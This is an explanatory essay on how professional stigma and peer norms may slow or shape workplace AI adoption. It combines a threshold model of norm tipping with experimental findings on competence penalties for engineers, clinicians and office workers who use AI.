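# Can Professional Stigma and Peer Norms Slow or Shape AI Adoption?

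## What stigma, peer norms and AI adoption mean

Professional stigma against artificial intelligence (AI) is the loss of standing that people can suffer among colleagues when they use AI in their work. An engineer may face it in code review, where colleagues read a program before it goes into use. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 1,026 engineers saw identical code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, although the author had broken no rule. A lower rating for identical work is a competence penalty.

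Such penalties may change how whole occupations work. An engineer who expects to lose colleagues' respect for using AI may avoid it or use it secretly. The engineer may also ignore that risk if promotion depends on a manager who wants the work done faster. Some AI researchers want to apply the same pressure in their own field, to make work on the most powerful systems disreputable. Whether any of this affects AI adoption depends on how much influence colleagues have over one another and on what counts as adoption.

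### Stigma and norms

The sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma in 1963 as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". In *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, Link and Phelan build on this with a stricter definition, in which people label a difference, link the label to an undesirable stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and treat the labelled people worse. This counts as stigma only if the people doing the labelling have enough power to cause harm. In their example, patients in a psychiatric programme call some of the clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The clinicians do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients control nothing that the clinicians need.

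In debates about AI at work, "stigma" is used more loosely to mean a loss of standing in others' eyes because of something a person does or is associated with. People can stop using a chatbot or hide that they use one, and a lower score in code review is minor compared with what people with schizophrenia face. Power still matters, though. A junior copywriter who looks down on the managing director for writing memos with a chatbot does the director no harm, but if the director thinks less of the copywriter for the same habit, the copywriter may not get the next account.

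Stigma of this sort usually enforces a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. A peer norm is an unwritten rule that members of a profession expect one another to follow and enforce through approval and disapproval. For example, a newsroom has a peer norm against printing unchecked quotations if reporters who did so would lose their colleagues' respect, whether or not the staff handbook mentions quotations.

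*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) shows why it is useful to distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people believe their colleagues do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe their colleagues approve or disapprove of. An associate at a law firm may believe that most of the other associates draft contracts with AI (descriptive) and that the partners look down on the practice (injunctive). The first belief encourages the associate to use AI, while the second discourages it.

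Cialdini and colleagues tested that kind of conflict on litter, which nearly everyone condemns. They left handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, drawing their attention to the floor. Visible evidence of what others had done influenced people even though the injunctive norm was the same in both conditions. Littering in a car park is very different from using AI in a law firm, but the result suggests that an office where everyone can see AI in use may draw people in while most of them still say they disapprove.

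Both kinds of norm consist of beliefs, which can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Professionals who hide their AI use could lead their colleagues to make the same error. According to McDonald and Crandall (2015), people tend to follow descriptive norms sincerely, whereas their conformity to injunctive norms is often managed and conflicted. Disapproval may therefore lead to a good deal of outward compliance, including hidden use, in which people use AI but conceal it from those who might object.

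A formal rule is a written requirement with a stated sanction, such as a law, a licence condition, a union contract or a journal policy. If the law firm forbids associates to paste client documents into an outside chatbot and threatens to dismiss anyone who does, that is a formal rule. The partners can repeal it at their next meeting, but they have no comparable way to change their associates' opinion of people who use chatbots.

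### The hold that professions have on their members

Colleagues' opinions matter in any workplace, but they matter more in the professions. *Community, Market, and Hierarchy in the Evolving Organization of Professional Work* (Adler and Kwon, 2007) explains why, using the case of American medicine. Hierarchies coordinate work through authority, markets through price, and communities through trust, and professional work has traditionally relied mainly on trust. Professions justify this by claiming that clients and managers cannot judge the work well enough, so fellow professionals must. In exchange for freedom from outside control, members accept discipline from their peers.

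Much of that discipline takes hold during training. Medical school and residency, or graduate school and the years as an associate, teach a professional identity along with the skills. William Goode's essay *Community Within a Community* adds that some professions isolate their recruits for several years. A doctor trained this way may feel uneasy about breaking a custom even if no colleague notices. The rest of the discipline comes from concern for reputation. Clients who cannot judge quality rely on what other professionals think, and a surgeon who depends on referrals loses income when the referring physicians lose confidence.

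In some fields, professionals depend on a licence as well as their reputation. A licence is legal authority to work in an occupation, which a government agency grants and can withdraw. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 71.3% of American healthcare practitioners and technical staff hold a licence, as do 59.8% of people in legal occupations. The share is 9.8% in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media and 6.4% in computer and mathematical work, compared with 21.6% for all workers. Illustrators and software engineers who disapprove of a colleague's use of AI have no licensing board to complain to, but code review gives engineers a say over whether a colleague's work is accepted.

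Employers limit this power. Adler and Kwon note that salaried engineers answer mainly to a hierarchy, and physicians are moving the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice* reports an American Medical Association survey in which 42.2% of physicians worked in physician-owned practices in 2024, down from 60% in 2012. ISMA's *Fewer than one-fifth of US physicians are employed by a physician-owned practice* reports a count by the consultancy Avalere Health, in which hospitals, health systems and corporations employed 82% of physicians at the start of 2026. That figure may be too high, because the count may have treated some physician-owned corporations as corporate owners, according to Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent*. On either measure, most American physicians now work for an organisation that someone else owns, and that organisation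 chooses the software.

Clients also limit how much professional norms can slow AI adoption. A large corporation with its own legal department is less likely than a family making a will to accept that only lawyers can judge legal work, and it can ask why it is paying for hours that AI could save.

Finally, outsiders may take over some of a profession's work even if its members disapprove. Utah has become the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the programme stopped. State and federal law would ordinarily forbid the programme, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state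 controls a profession's legal monopoly and can lend part of it to others, including a chatbot, which peer disapproval cannot influence.

### What "adoption" runs together

The Utah case also shows that the word "adoption" is ambiguous, because an AI system went into service there without any doctor having to adopt it. Strictly, adoption is the use of AI in actual work, measured by how many people use it and how heavily. Writers often use the word for several other things too, which can change independently and which different people control.

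| Outcome | What one would measure | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How many people use AI in their work | Workers and their managers |
| Intensity | How often they use it, and for how much of the work | Workers and their managers |
| Tasks | Which work they give to AI and which they keep | Workers, within employers' and professional rules |
| Disclosure | Whether they tell colleagues, clients or the public | Workers, unless a rule compels them |
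| Deployment | How fast companies release AI systems and build them into products and workplaces | Company executives and regulators |
| Advance of frontier AI | How fast the most capable systems improve | A small number of AI companies, their staff and their investors |

In the United States, AI use has become more frequent while the number of users has been levelling off. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 employees in a Gallup panel from 2023 to early 2026. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. Since 2024, most of that growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, with few newcomers. Counting only the number of users would therefore miss most of the recent growth in frequent use.

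The tasks people use AI for matter as much as the hours they spend using it. *AI & Human Behaviour*, a guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, describes adoption as a continuum from shallow to deep. Shallow adoption is occasional use for emails and summaries, while deep adoption builds AI into complex core work such as making decisions. If every doctor in a hospital drafted letters with AI but none consulted it on a diagnosis, use would be universal but adoption would be shallow. The guide also warns that employees may use their own AI tools "in the shadows". This is a problem for researchers as well as managers, because people who hide their use from colleagues may also hide it from surveys.

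Ordinary colleagues have less influence over deployment and the advance of frontier AI than over adoption. A translator's contempt for machine translation can affect other translators, but it affects the company that sells the software only if customers share it. It may not affect the researchers who build the underlying system at all unless their own peers come to feel the same way.

### Slowing and shaping

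A norm slows adoption when people use AI less, or later, than they would without the norm. It shapes adoption when people still use AI, but in a different way. Translators who refuse all machine drafts slow adoption. If they accept machine drafts of instruction manuals, insist on reading every line, and translate novels themselves, they mostly shape it, though they also slow it for novels.

Stigma and peer norms may slow AI adoption, but this is hard to observe because no one can see how fast adoption would have grown without them. Even rapid growth might have been faster without disapproval. Their effect on how people use AI is easier to see, in the tasks people choose and the checks they insist on. Makridis found that frequent users who trusted their leaders leaned towards learning and generating ideas, and away from routine automation. This is an association in survey answers, and firms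 that earn trust may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the social climate can change what people do with a tool they already use.

Norms that shape AI adoption do not always improve it. A norm that leads people to hide their AI use can leave the amount of AI-assisted work unchanged while denying colleagues the chance to check it.

### A real brake, or only a delay

People who think disapproval slows AI adoption can point to the company behind the engineers' experiment. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reports that the company gave 28,696 software engineers an AI tool that its own tests had shown could raise productivity by 30%. Although the company actively promoted the tool, only 41% of the engineers used it in the first year. Acar and colleagues argue that companies attend to access, training and infrastructure but overlook the social dynamics that determine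 whether staff use the tools they have.

A norm depends on each person expecting others to uphold it, so it can last long after it has stopped benefiting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of corruption, which persists in some societies despite the severe harm it does. Some people also object to AI on moral grounds, which productivity figures do not address. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research in which between 11% and 39% of participants, depending on the AI application, opposed its use and said that proof of benefit would not change their minds.

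The 41% is weaker evidence than it looks. In another experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team offered people a chatbot to help them find answers on government web pages, and only 40% sent it a message, even though they had no colleagues to impress. People can leave a useful tool unused out of habit alone, so we can't tell from a low rate of use how much of the reluctance is fear of being thought incompetent.

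The opposite view is that disapproval only delays the adoption of profitable tools. The penalty is thought to come from people who do not use AI, so it should shrink as pay and competition lead more people to use it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable penalty among 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. The paper also notes that the penalty in the earlier experiment came from reviewers who had not adopted the tool. Norms do sometimes collapse quickly, as tolerance of smoking in public did.

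The evidence also doesn't show whether reviewers who use AI are lenient because using it changed their minds or whether they took it up because they never minded it. The second explanation is less plausible at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI, but Microsoft is a single technology company that is unusually comfortable with AI. Butler and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. They also acknowledge that other researchers expect the loss of trust to persist, having found that it shrank but did not vanish among technology-friendly judges.

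Both sides can accept that the penalty is real in some places. They disagree about whether AI use can spread to sceptics while the penalty lasts, and the answer may well differ between an engineer whose manager counts finished work and a physician whose peers decide whether to recommend them. They also tend to care about different outcomes. A delay of two or three years matters little to someone interested in how many people will eventually use AI, but it may be most of what a norm could offer someone who wants time to write safeguards before hospitals depend on the technology.

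## How peer disapproval enters a worker's decision, and when it collapses

A worker deciding whether to use AI weighs the tool's benefits against what colleagues might think. Simple arithmetic shows how, when everyone in an office makes this choice, fear of disapproval can keep them all from adopting a useful tool for years and then stop holding them back within months.

### One worker's choice

Take a paralegal who could use AI to summarise case files. Let b be the private gain: time saved and a better chance of a bonus, less the trouble of checking the output. Let q be the chance that colleagues find out, and s the cost of disapproval, meaning what the paralegal would give up to keep the good opinion of the whole office. Finally, let p be the share of colleagues who already use AI. If only those who do not use it disapprove, the paralegal uses AI when

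b > q × s × (1 − p)

Suppose q is one half and s is 40 dollars a day. When no one in the office uses AI, the expected penalty is 20 dollars a day, so a paralegal who would gain 15 dollars a day from the tool doesn't use it. If three in ten colleagues use AI, the expected penalty falls to 14 dollars and the same paralegal starts using it, though the gain is still 15 dollars.

The cost s comes from Akerlof (1980), who showed in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence* that a custom can persist without erosion even when it is bad for each person who follows it, if people who break it lose reputation. The factor (1 − p) follows Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), who studied the norm of living off one's own work in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* and assumed that people feel it more strongly when more of the population follows it.

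*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, defines a person's threshold as the share of a group who must act before that person will. The paralegal's threshold is 25%, because the penalty drops to 15 when a quarter of the office uses AI. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot unprompted, one who will join a single rioter, one who will join two, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins triggers the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does, and an office where nobody uses AI may still have many workers who would like to.

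### From one worker to the office

Workers gain different amounts from AI. Suppose that their gains run evenly from m − w to m + w, where m is the average gain and w is the distance from the average to either end. For any penalty within that range, the share of workers whose gain exceeds it is (m + w − penalty) / 2w. If a share p of the office uses AI today, the share who will want to use it next is therefore

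next share = (m + w − qs(1 − p)) / 2w

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. The office is at rest when the next share equals p. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

p* = (qs − m − w) / (qs − 2w)

This is a tipping share, the share of users above which the norm stops holding, under two conditions. The first is qs > m + w, which means that in an office with no users the penalty exceeds even the keenest worker's gain, so nobody starts using AI. The second is m > w, which means that even the least keen worker gains something, so everyone uses AI once the penalty has gone. Together they imply qs > 2w, so each new user lowers the penalty enough to bring in more than one other. An office just above p* therefore climbs to full use, and one just below it falls back to none.

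Without those conditions, the formula can be misleading. With qs = 20, m = 10 and w = 12, it gives 50%, but adoption in that office moves towards 50% from either side and stays there. This is because its workers' gains vary so much that each new user brings in less than one other.

Now let qs = 20 and w = 8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real office.

| Average gain, m | Range of gains | Penalty with no users | Tipping share |
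|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 18 | 20 | 50% |
| 11 | 3 to 19 | 20 | 25% |
| 12 | 4 to 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 10, with q halved | 2 to 18 | 10 | None: everyone ends up using AI |

Suppose m = 10 and 40% of the office tries AI during a pilot. The penalty falls to 12, but only 37.5% of workers gain more than that from using AI, so a few stop. This raises the penalty to 12.5, more workers stop, and by the eighth round nobody uses AI. If 60% had tried it, the penalty would have been 8, 62.5% of workers would have wanted to use it, and everyone would have been using it by the eighth round.

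Halving q at m = 10 removes the barrier. With no users, the penalty is now 10, and half the staff gain more than that, so they start using AI. The penalty then drops to 5, which raises use to 81%. That brings the penalty below 2, the smallest gain in the office, so everyone uses AI.

The sudden jump can also occur when thresholds are not evenly spread. Granovetter tried bell-shaped thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As the standard deviation increased, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The norm can also persist when AI use is a matter of degree. In *The Theory of Social Custom*, Romer (1984) showed that customs can survive when the sanction grows continuously with the size of the violation, as it might if colleagues minded a chatbot-written email less than a chatbot-written legal brief.

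### Why a norm can hold for years and then fail

Suppose that AI improves and the average gain rises from $10 by 25 cents each year. For eight years nobody in the office uses AI, and anyone tracking use would conclude that the norm was as strong as ever. Meanwhile, the tipping share falls from 50% to zero. After that, a single user is enough to lead everyone else in the office to start using it.

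A pilot covering 30% of staff would die out if run in the first year but spread through the office if run in the fifth, when m is 11. Two firms could run the same programme with almost identical staff and draw opposite conclusions about whether their people accept AI. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reports a similar result for green behaviour from its own threshold model, in which the same intervention can tip a norm, have little effect or produce a backlash, depending on people's social preferences and the cost of adopting the behaviour.

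The collapse is also hard to reverse. If the average gain falls back to 10 after everyone has adopted, nobody stops, because the penalty is now zero and even the least keen worker still gains 2. A month of impossible deadlines that pushed 60% of the office into using AI could end the norm for good. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2003), in *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, found this kind of persistence in social insurance, where a temporary shock can have lasting effects if the norm adjusts with a delay.

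The norm weakens when AI use is harder to see, just as it does when the gains from AI rise. In the example, the average gain has to rise by 20%, from 10 to 12, before the tipping share reaches zero. A 10% fall in q has the same effect, because it cuts qs from 20 to 18, which is the keenest worker's gain. Working from home lowers q, as do word-processor AI features that leave no trace in the document, while labelling AI-assisted work raises it. Almog (2025) found in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that freelancers followed AI recommendations less often when an evaluator could see them doing so.

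But secrecy also hides p. The spread to full use at half the original q depends on workers noticing how many colleagues have started. If each of them goes on believing that nobody else uses AI, the expected penalty stays at 10 and use stops at half the office. Each user then misjudges their colleagues, as the landlords in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example did. People still follow the norm in what they say at meetings, though half of them use AI at their desks. Publishing the true figure from a staff survey would cut the expected penalty to 5, and use would then spread to the rest of the office.

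### What experiments on tipping have found

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority can overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and the pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own choices and their partner's, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

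The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group where confederates made up less than 25% and one where they made up at least 25%. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In every group at or above 25%, most of the other participants were using it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one trial, the group where most people switched had only one more confederate than the group where most didn't.

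The result is good evidence that tipping happens among real people, but it is weak evidence of where the tipping point would be in a profession. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one name to another, whereas workers gain from AI whether or not their colleagues use it. The confederates also used the new name with every partner, but some workers hide their AI use from colleagues. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives estimates of the critical mass from 3.5% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) found in a model that the critical mass can be very small when people have only a limited tendency to change their views, and that it also depends on the size of the groups in which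 people interact.

Who talks to whom also matters. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reviews work by Centola and others in which clustered networks and reinforcement from several neighbours help a new convention spread. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will join a riot only once half the crowd has joined. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, that person stays out. But if the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends double weight, the perceived share rises to 52.5% and the person joins. An associate whose own team uses AI may therefore start using it long before the law firm as a whole reaches any tipping point.

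Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a situation closer to that of an office where AI keeps improving. Their participants' preferences shifted gradually, and each person had to weigh the benefit of leaving the old norm against the penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that harmed the group survived. The people who started the change tolerated risk more and disliked conformity more than others did. The researchers knew which norm was harmful, but professionals who disapprove of AI often believe that their norm protects clients or the quality of the work. High penalties for non-conformity would preserve that norm whether or not they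 were right.

### Regret without an audience

Colleagues can influence a choice even if none of them finds out about it. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee can ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool. Each participant read which option either colleagues or a superior usually chose, which one the employee chose, and that the client was disappointed with the report. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much regret they would feel in the employee's place.

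Using AI raised regret by 0.89 points on average, while going against the norm raised it by 0.25. The researchers had expected the norm to matter more. When AI was the usual choice, the extra regret from using it fell from 1.14 points to 0.62. Whether the norm came from colleagues or from the boss made no significant difference.

The averages for participants who had observed colleagues show where the norm had its effect:

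| What colleagues usually did | Employee used AI | Employee asked the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a senior analyst | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Used AI | 3.82 | 3.10 |

Employees who asked the analyst regretted it about equally whether or not their colleagues would have used AI. Those who used AI felt worse when their colleagues would not have. One possible reason is that a senior analyst can take some of the blame. Blaming the analyst was a recurring theme when participants explained the decision to ask the analyst despite a norm favouring AI.

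The study's results describe only imagined regret after a failure, because participants did not choose between AI and the analyst and every story ended badly. The researchers also left out any sign of what colleagues approved of, to isolate the effect of what colleagues did. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, some of them about medical decisions, found that a norm favouring AI could completely reverse people's aversion to algorithms.

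If the regret is real, it should be counted in the private gain b, because people feel it even when q is zero. Secrecy would not remove it, and more than half of it would remain after AI had become normal. A worker who expects to regret a failure with AI more than a failure with a human adviser needs a larger gain before starting to use AI, whatever their colleagues think.

### If users go on disapproving

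The model's weakest assumption is that people stop disapproving of AI users once they become users themselves. Suppose instead that users disapprove with a fraction c of the strength of non-users. The penalty becomes qs × (1 − p + cp), and the tipping share becomes

p* = (qs − m − w) / (qs(1 − c) − 2w)

In the example with m = 10, a c of 5% raises the tipping share from 50% to 67%, and a c of 10% raises it to 100%. If c is above 10%, the norm would survive even a manager's order that the entire office use AI, because use would drift back to zero once the order lapsed.

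The evidence on c is mixed. Butler and colleagues report that in the experiment with 1,026 engineers, the competence penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted the AI tool and 0.02 among those who had. This supports the original assumption and, at face value, puts c at about 4% and the tipping share in the example at 64%. The absence of a penalty at Microsoft also fits, though Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label, and a missed label would hide a penalty. But Almog found that workers who had used AI recommendations themselves still marked others down for relying on them. That experiment had no comparison group of non-users, so it cannot show how large c is.

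If c is high, the norm erodes gradually instead of collapsing. Suppose that users disapprove half as strongly as non-users. The first users still appear when the average gain passes 12, but each new user now brings in less than one other, so use rises in step with the gains. It reaches 17% at an average gain of 13, 50% at 15 and 100% at 18. With these numbers, the sudden jump disappears whenever c is above 20%. Some stigma would remain even at full use. At an average gain of 18, every worker in that office uses AI and still expects to lose 10 dollars a day in colleagues' esteem.

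## How harshly colleagues judge people who use AI

Several research teams have measured how much esteem people lose by using AI. They showed raters the same work or the same worker, changed only what they said about AI, and compared the ratings. Most raters marked the AI user down. Ratings fell by about a third of a standard deviation among engineers and about one and a half standard deviations among hospital clinicians, but raters who used AI themselves often did not mark AI users down.

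### Office workers and the suspicion of laziness

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 4,439 people for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined finishing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

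To find out whether the fear was justified, the researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a human coworker, or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The comparison with human help suggests that they were not judging AI users simply for getting help. The researchers wrote 384 versions of the description, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty appeared regardless of these details. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, quotes Reif as saying this surprised her because she had thought a 25-year-old might be judged differently from someone over 40.

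In the next experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on the performance of the candidate they chose. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick the candidate who did not use it, while those who used it often tended to pick the daily user. The experiment doesn't show whether the managers who rejected AI users disliked them or expected them to do worse.

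Finally, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional tools like Microsoft Office. Raters who did not use AI tended to see the AI users as lazy and therefore a worse fit for the job, especially when it was manual. On the digital task, the penalty disappeared and the AI users were rated slightly higher. Using a chatbot is not evidence of how well someone writes by hand, so raters of the manual task could rely only on the stereotype. Some of the penalty thus depends on whether AI suits the work.

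All these raters were judging strangers from a few lines of text, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who know each other. Someone who has watched a colleague work hard for ten years has better evidence of their effort than a note saying they used a chatbot. Job applicants, new recruits and freelancers have no such record with the people judging them, so the experiments may be quite realistic for them.

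### Engineers and identical code

*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary from the Fuqua School of Business, where the three researchers worked, gives writing and coding as examples of tasks on which AI users face less risk of harsh judgment. The code-review experiment by Acar and colleagues suggests that coders who use AI still face that risk.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports how engineers reviewing code rated the coder's competence on an 11-point scale. Each engineer read that the coder was a man or a woman, and that the coder had or had not used AI. The average competence rating was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. This 9% drop equals 0.31 standard deviations, a fairly small effect by the usual conventions. Ratings of the code itself, 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, did not differ significantly.

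The average conceals large differences between groups:

| Who rated whom | Drop in competence rating when AI had supposedly helped |
|---|---|
| All reviewers, male coder | 0.41 |
| All reviewers, female coder | 0.83 |
| Reviewers who had adopted the AI tool | No significant change |
| Reviewers who had not | 0.90 |
| Male reviewers who had not, female coder | 1.79 |

Reviewers also gave women lower marks than men overall, 6.21 against 6.77, for the same code. The gender gap was nearly as large as the AI gap, and a woman who used AI faced both. When AI had supposedly helped, reviewers credited the woman with 35% of the work and the man with 40%. HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* quotes one of the researchers, Phyliss Gai, as saying that male engineers face no penalty, although the drop of 0.41 suggests that they face a smaller one. Gai also said that senior men who had not adopted AI imposed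 the penalty most often. If so, it often came from people with more power than most to deny someone a promotion.

Acar and colleagues also report a larger penalty for older workers, but the evidence is thinner because the experiment varied the coder's gender, not age. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, those aged 32 and over expected slightly more damage to their manager's opinion of them than younger engineers did (1.96 against 1.77 on a seven-point scale). Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, and they measure what engineers expect, not how colleagues treat them.

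### Doctors who let AI lead and doctors who check

The penalty was much larger in medicine. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, a story about a physician who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions, in which the physician used no AI, used generative AI as the main decision-making tool, or used it only to verify the decision.

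| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the physician who relied mainly on AI 2.14 points lower on clinical skill, or about 1.5 standard deviations. That is nearly five times the effect among the engineers, though the designs differ. The engineers could see that the code was good, whereas the clinicians read about a physician who had left much of the reasoning to AI.

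Describing AI as a second check recovered a little over half of the skill rating that physicians lost for using it. Yang and colleagues attribute the penalty to discounting, in which observers give a person less credit when they see that a tool contributed. By that account, a physician who chooses a treatment before consulting AI should lose less credit to the tool. Clinicians also have a medical reason to consult AI second, because a doctor who starts from its answer is more likely to look for evidence that confirms it and overlook other diagnoses.

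The remaining 0.94 points are harder to justify medically, since checking a decision should rarely make it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that visible use of AI may undermine a physician's reputation for expertise, perhaps because a wish to check looks like doubt. The clinicians still rated AI as useful for accurate assessment, at 4.30 out of 7, or 4.96 for a version customised by their own institution. Those scores are only modestly above the midpoint, so their enthusiasm for AI was limited.

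The respondents may not be typical, because the researchers recruited through a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians and another 123 people started the survey without finishing it. But members of the public react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book appointments with them.

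### The cost of mentioning it

These studies could be out of date if opinion has softened as AI has spread. Atlassian, which sells workplace software and so has an interest in offices being comfortable with AI, ran an experiment with 961 American knowledge workers between 30 March and 7 April 2026. They all evaluated the same email, in which a hypothetical colleague summarised a business proposal. A short note described how the colleague had done the work. For some participants the note didn't mention AI, and for others it disclosed AI use, in varying detail and with different reasons.

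Participants who read a disclosure were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also reports that these participants rated the colleague as ten times lazier. That ratio can make the effect sound larger than it is, since a rise from 2% to 20% of raters calling the colleague lazy would produce it.

The comparison group's note did not mention AI, so participants who read it may well have assumed that the colleague used AI too. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 knowledge workers, 94% had used AI at work in the previous month. The 24-point difference may therefore be a penalty for mentioning AI rather than for using it.

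The reason the colleague gave also made a difference. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% of participants would recommend them, compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped to support the team and the client. Both figures were much lower than for the colleague who didn't mention AI.

Atlassian then asked participants how their own teams treat AI, on a range from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among those whose workplaces celebrated it, the laziness penalty almost vanished, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than the colleague who disclosed nothing. Atlassian concludes that leaders should change the culture, a conclusion that suits its interests as a software vendor. But participants weren't randomly assigned to their workplaces, and people who like AI may seek out employers who celebrate it. Atlassian also notes that such workplaces are concentrated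 in technology-forward industries.

### Whether raters punish AI or low effort

The raters may object to the reduced effort rather than to AI itself, since someone who uses AI has probably spent less time on the task. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, describes two ways this can happen. Observers assume that an AI user has put less thought into the work, and they judge the work itself to be worse because they treat time and effort as signs of quality.

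The judgment also depends on the task. According to *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people judge someone's character most harshly for low effort when the task is social, because it suggests that the person is less authentic and cares less. A manager who has a chatbot write a farewell message to a retiring colleague will probably look worse than one who uses it to book the room.

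The experiments on office workers support part of this account. Reif and colleagues found that AI help drew harsher ratings than help from a human, so raters were not simply objecting to help. They may still have assumed that asking a coworker takes more effort than asking a chatbot. In Atlassian's experiment, the team-minded explanation raised the share of raters who saw real effort from 45% to 56%, but the AI user still scored below the silent colleague. An experiment that told raters how many hours each employee had worked would better show whether they object to low effort or to AI itself. If the problem is effort, workers can defend themselves by showing how carefully they checked the output, but if it is AI itself, they can only wait for opinions to change or keep quiet.

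Disapproval of AI users goes beyond lower ratings. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment with real stakes in which people gave up some of their own resources to punish those who had relied on a language model. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers come to see people who work with AI as dependent on it, and help them less. Losing that help could affect someone for longer than any single performance review, especially a newcomer who still needs to ask a lot of questions.

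### Whether the shaming is fair

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who does not use AI to write, thinks the shaming is inconsistent. In *Against AI-shaming*, Lessig (2026) points out that important people constantly have others write for them, and that everyone knows this and has learned to ignore it. He asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he adds that a culture that shames the relatively powerless for using AI should also "shame the relatively powerful for using staff".

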